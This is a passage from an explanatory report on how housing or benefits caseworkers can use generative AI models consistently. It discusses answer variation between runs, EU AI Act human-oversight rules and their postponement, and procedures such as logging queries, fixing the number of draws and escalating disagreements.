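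Scher (2025), in *The Risks of Generative Interpretation*, looks for ambiguity in eight cases from another federal appeals court. Instead of querying GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly, Scher reads the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. This avoids the chance variation in a small sample of answers, but the probabilities describe the model's use of the words, which may differ from how people use them.

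Newsom was unusually well protected against variation in the model's answers, because precedent fixed the outcome and another judge had reached the same definition from dictionaries. A caseworker with no independent basis for a decision is more exposed to that variation.

### What does EU law ask of overseers?

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14, in the version adopted in 2024, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

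- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, override its output, or stop it.

These rules don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 14. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as eligibility for benefits. For AI in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028.

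Article 14 does not mention differences between repeated runs of a system. The duty to understand the system's limitations could cover them, especially if the provider tells the office how often the model's answer reverses between runs. But if each file shows only the answer from one run, a caseworker could understand the model, know about automation bias and feel free to override any answer, and the office could still approve one applicant and refuse another with an identical file.

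The technical standards that will support the Act could still include a more specific requirement to test repeated runs. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The others are still in development.

### Comparing the procedures

An office doesn't have to wait for the law to change how its caseworkers use a model. The table compares six procedures.

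| Procedure | What it should change | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record your own judgement first | Less over-reliance, and a record of who changed their mind | Tested with people: reduces over-reliance | A full review of every file before the AI helps |
| Fix the number of queries | No stopping at a welcome answer | Calculation | More answers to process |
| Log every draw | Supervisors can see discarded answers | Inference from what selective reporting hides | Storage, privacy and time to read the logs |
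| Show two answers | Instability becomes visible | Tested with people: conflict mostly lowers reliance on right and wrong advice alike | More reading, and false reassurance when the answers match |
| Escalate on disagreement | Doubtful files get a second reviewer | Partly tested: automatic second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance | Senior staff time and delay |
| Give feedback | Reliance follows the model's real record | Tested with people: they learned to follow bad models less | Right answers arrive late or never |

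Good evidence supports having people record their own judgement before they see an AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The order may matter less for doctors using a recent model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

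In the 70% example, recording a first answer would do little to improve consistency unless it greatly reduced reliance. If the caseworker followed "approve" advice 50% of the time instead of 80%, identical cases would still get different decisions 46% of the time. Caseworkers may also stick to what they have written, as students did after recording their estimates of the number of peas in a bowl.

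Fixing the number of queries prevents selective stopping, which can make a fairly informative "approve" nearly worthless. The office also needs to fix the wording and the model, or caseworkers could change those until they got the answer they wanted. If the model in the 70% example answered five times and the caseworker saw only the majority answer, it would be "approve" 84% of the time. Two identical cases would still get different decisions 44% of the time if the caseworker followed that answer 80% of the time, and 27% if they always did. Using the majority answer therefore makes decisions only slightly more consistent unless caseworkers respond to it the same way each time.

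Logging helps only if somebody checks the logs for patterns, such as a caseworker who asks again after most rejections but almost never after an approval. Caseworkers who know that a supervisor might look could become less likely to shop for answers, or they could switch to a private chatbot that leaves no record. An office could test the effect by introducing logging in some teams before others and comparing how often caseworkers ask again after each kind of answer. Newsom's appendix shows that a complete log is practical when the question is short and the decision matters.

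*Showing two answers* and *escalating on disagreement* both need at least two draws. When the two answers shown conflict, the caseworker has to decide what the conflict means. With escalation, software can compare the draws and send conflicting files to a second reviewer.

The number of files escalated would depend on the number of draws. Suppose one file in ten is like the 70% example and, on the rest, the model gives its usual answer 98% of the time. If the office escalated every file on which the draws disagreed, two draws per file would escalate 8% of all files, including 42% of the unstable ones. Five draws would escalate 17% of all files, including 83% of the unstable ones. In both cases, the model would normally be steady on about half of the escalated files. The office would also miss every error that the model repeats on each draw.

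An office can catch some of those repeated errors by escalating cases where the caseworker's recorded judgement differs from the AI's answer. In 219 of the CORA study's 736 decisions (30%), either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Escalating every disagreement would have sent all 219 to a second physician. Both were wrong in another 44 decisions (6%), and those where they chose the same wrong answer would not have been escalated. Escalating disagreements would catch far more errors than comparing two draws, but it would require a second opinion on at least three files in ten.

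Feedback has the clearest effect on whether people follow a good model more than a bad one, but a housing office gets little of it. The office may eventually learn that it approved an ineligible applicant, but it will seldom learn that it refused someone who qualified unless that person appeals. Caseworkers who see only the mistaken approvals could become too suspicious of the model's approvals and too trusting of its rejections.

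The office could fill part of the gap with old files that a panel of experienced staff has already decided. A caseworker could work through a few each month with the model's help and learn immediately which answers the panel thought right. If two caseworkers received the same file with advice from separate runs of the model, the office could also show them where their decisions differed and whether each had followed the model.
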